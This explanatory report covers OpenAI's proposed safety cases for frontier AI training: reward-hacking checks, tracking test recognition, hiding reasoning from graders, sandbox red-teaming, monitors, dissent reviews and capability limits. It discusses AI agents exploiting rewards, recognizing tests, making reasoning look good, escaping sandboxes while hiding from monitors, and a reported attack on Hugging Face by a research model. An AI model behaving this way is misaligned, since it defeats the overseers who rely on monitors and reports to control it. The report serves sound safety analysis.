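On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed, as a compromise, that a developer should have to write down why it believes any reinforcement learning run on a leading model is safe before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other dangerous industries have long used safety cases.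 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, defines them to cover training as well as deployment, which matters because the attack on Hugging Face came from a model that was mostly still in research.

OpenAI's guidelines combine several incomplete kinds of evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* describes the technical part. Under the guidelines, developers should search their training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, and penalize models that exploit them. They should track how often models recognize tests, and block a run if the rate passes a set threshold. The automatic graders shouldn't see a model's written reasoning, because the model might learn to make it look good. Developers should use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run. A monitoring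 system should watch the agents and pause a run before it causes harm.

The guidelines also try to stop people from believing what suits them, a risk that critics of safety cases often raise. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run, though they all work for a company that loses money by waiting. After a serious incident, researchers should look for the cause by repeating parts of the training with something removed or changed, and the company should publish what they find. OpenAI's explanation of the July attack included no such experiment.

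OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted that the plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI carried it out. The company had started to do so by November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or public release, and believes leading models should train with no live connection to the internet. OpenAI relies heavily on isolation during research because it can't yet fully trust the models' aims.

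The strength of such an argument depends on whether its layers fail independently. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 100 runs and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the failures are independent, an agent gets out unnoticed once in 10,000 runs. But an agent clever enough to escape may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the agents that escape, one gets out unnoticed every 200 runs on average. Engineers can often estimate how an ordinary machine's failures are related from its design, but for a language model they have to rely on trials and on whatever they can read of its reasoning.

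In a proposal reported in the press on December 1, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and they want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each one. At the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model, which OpenAI says gets harder as models improve. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.
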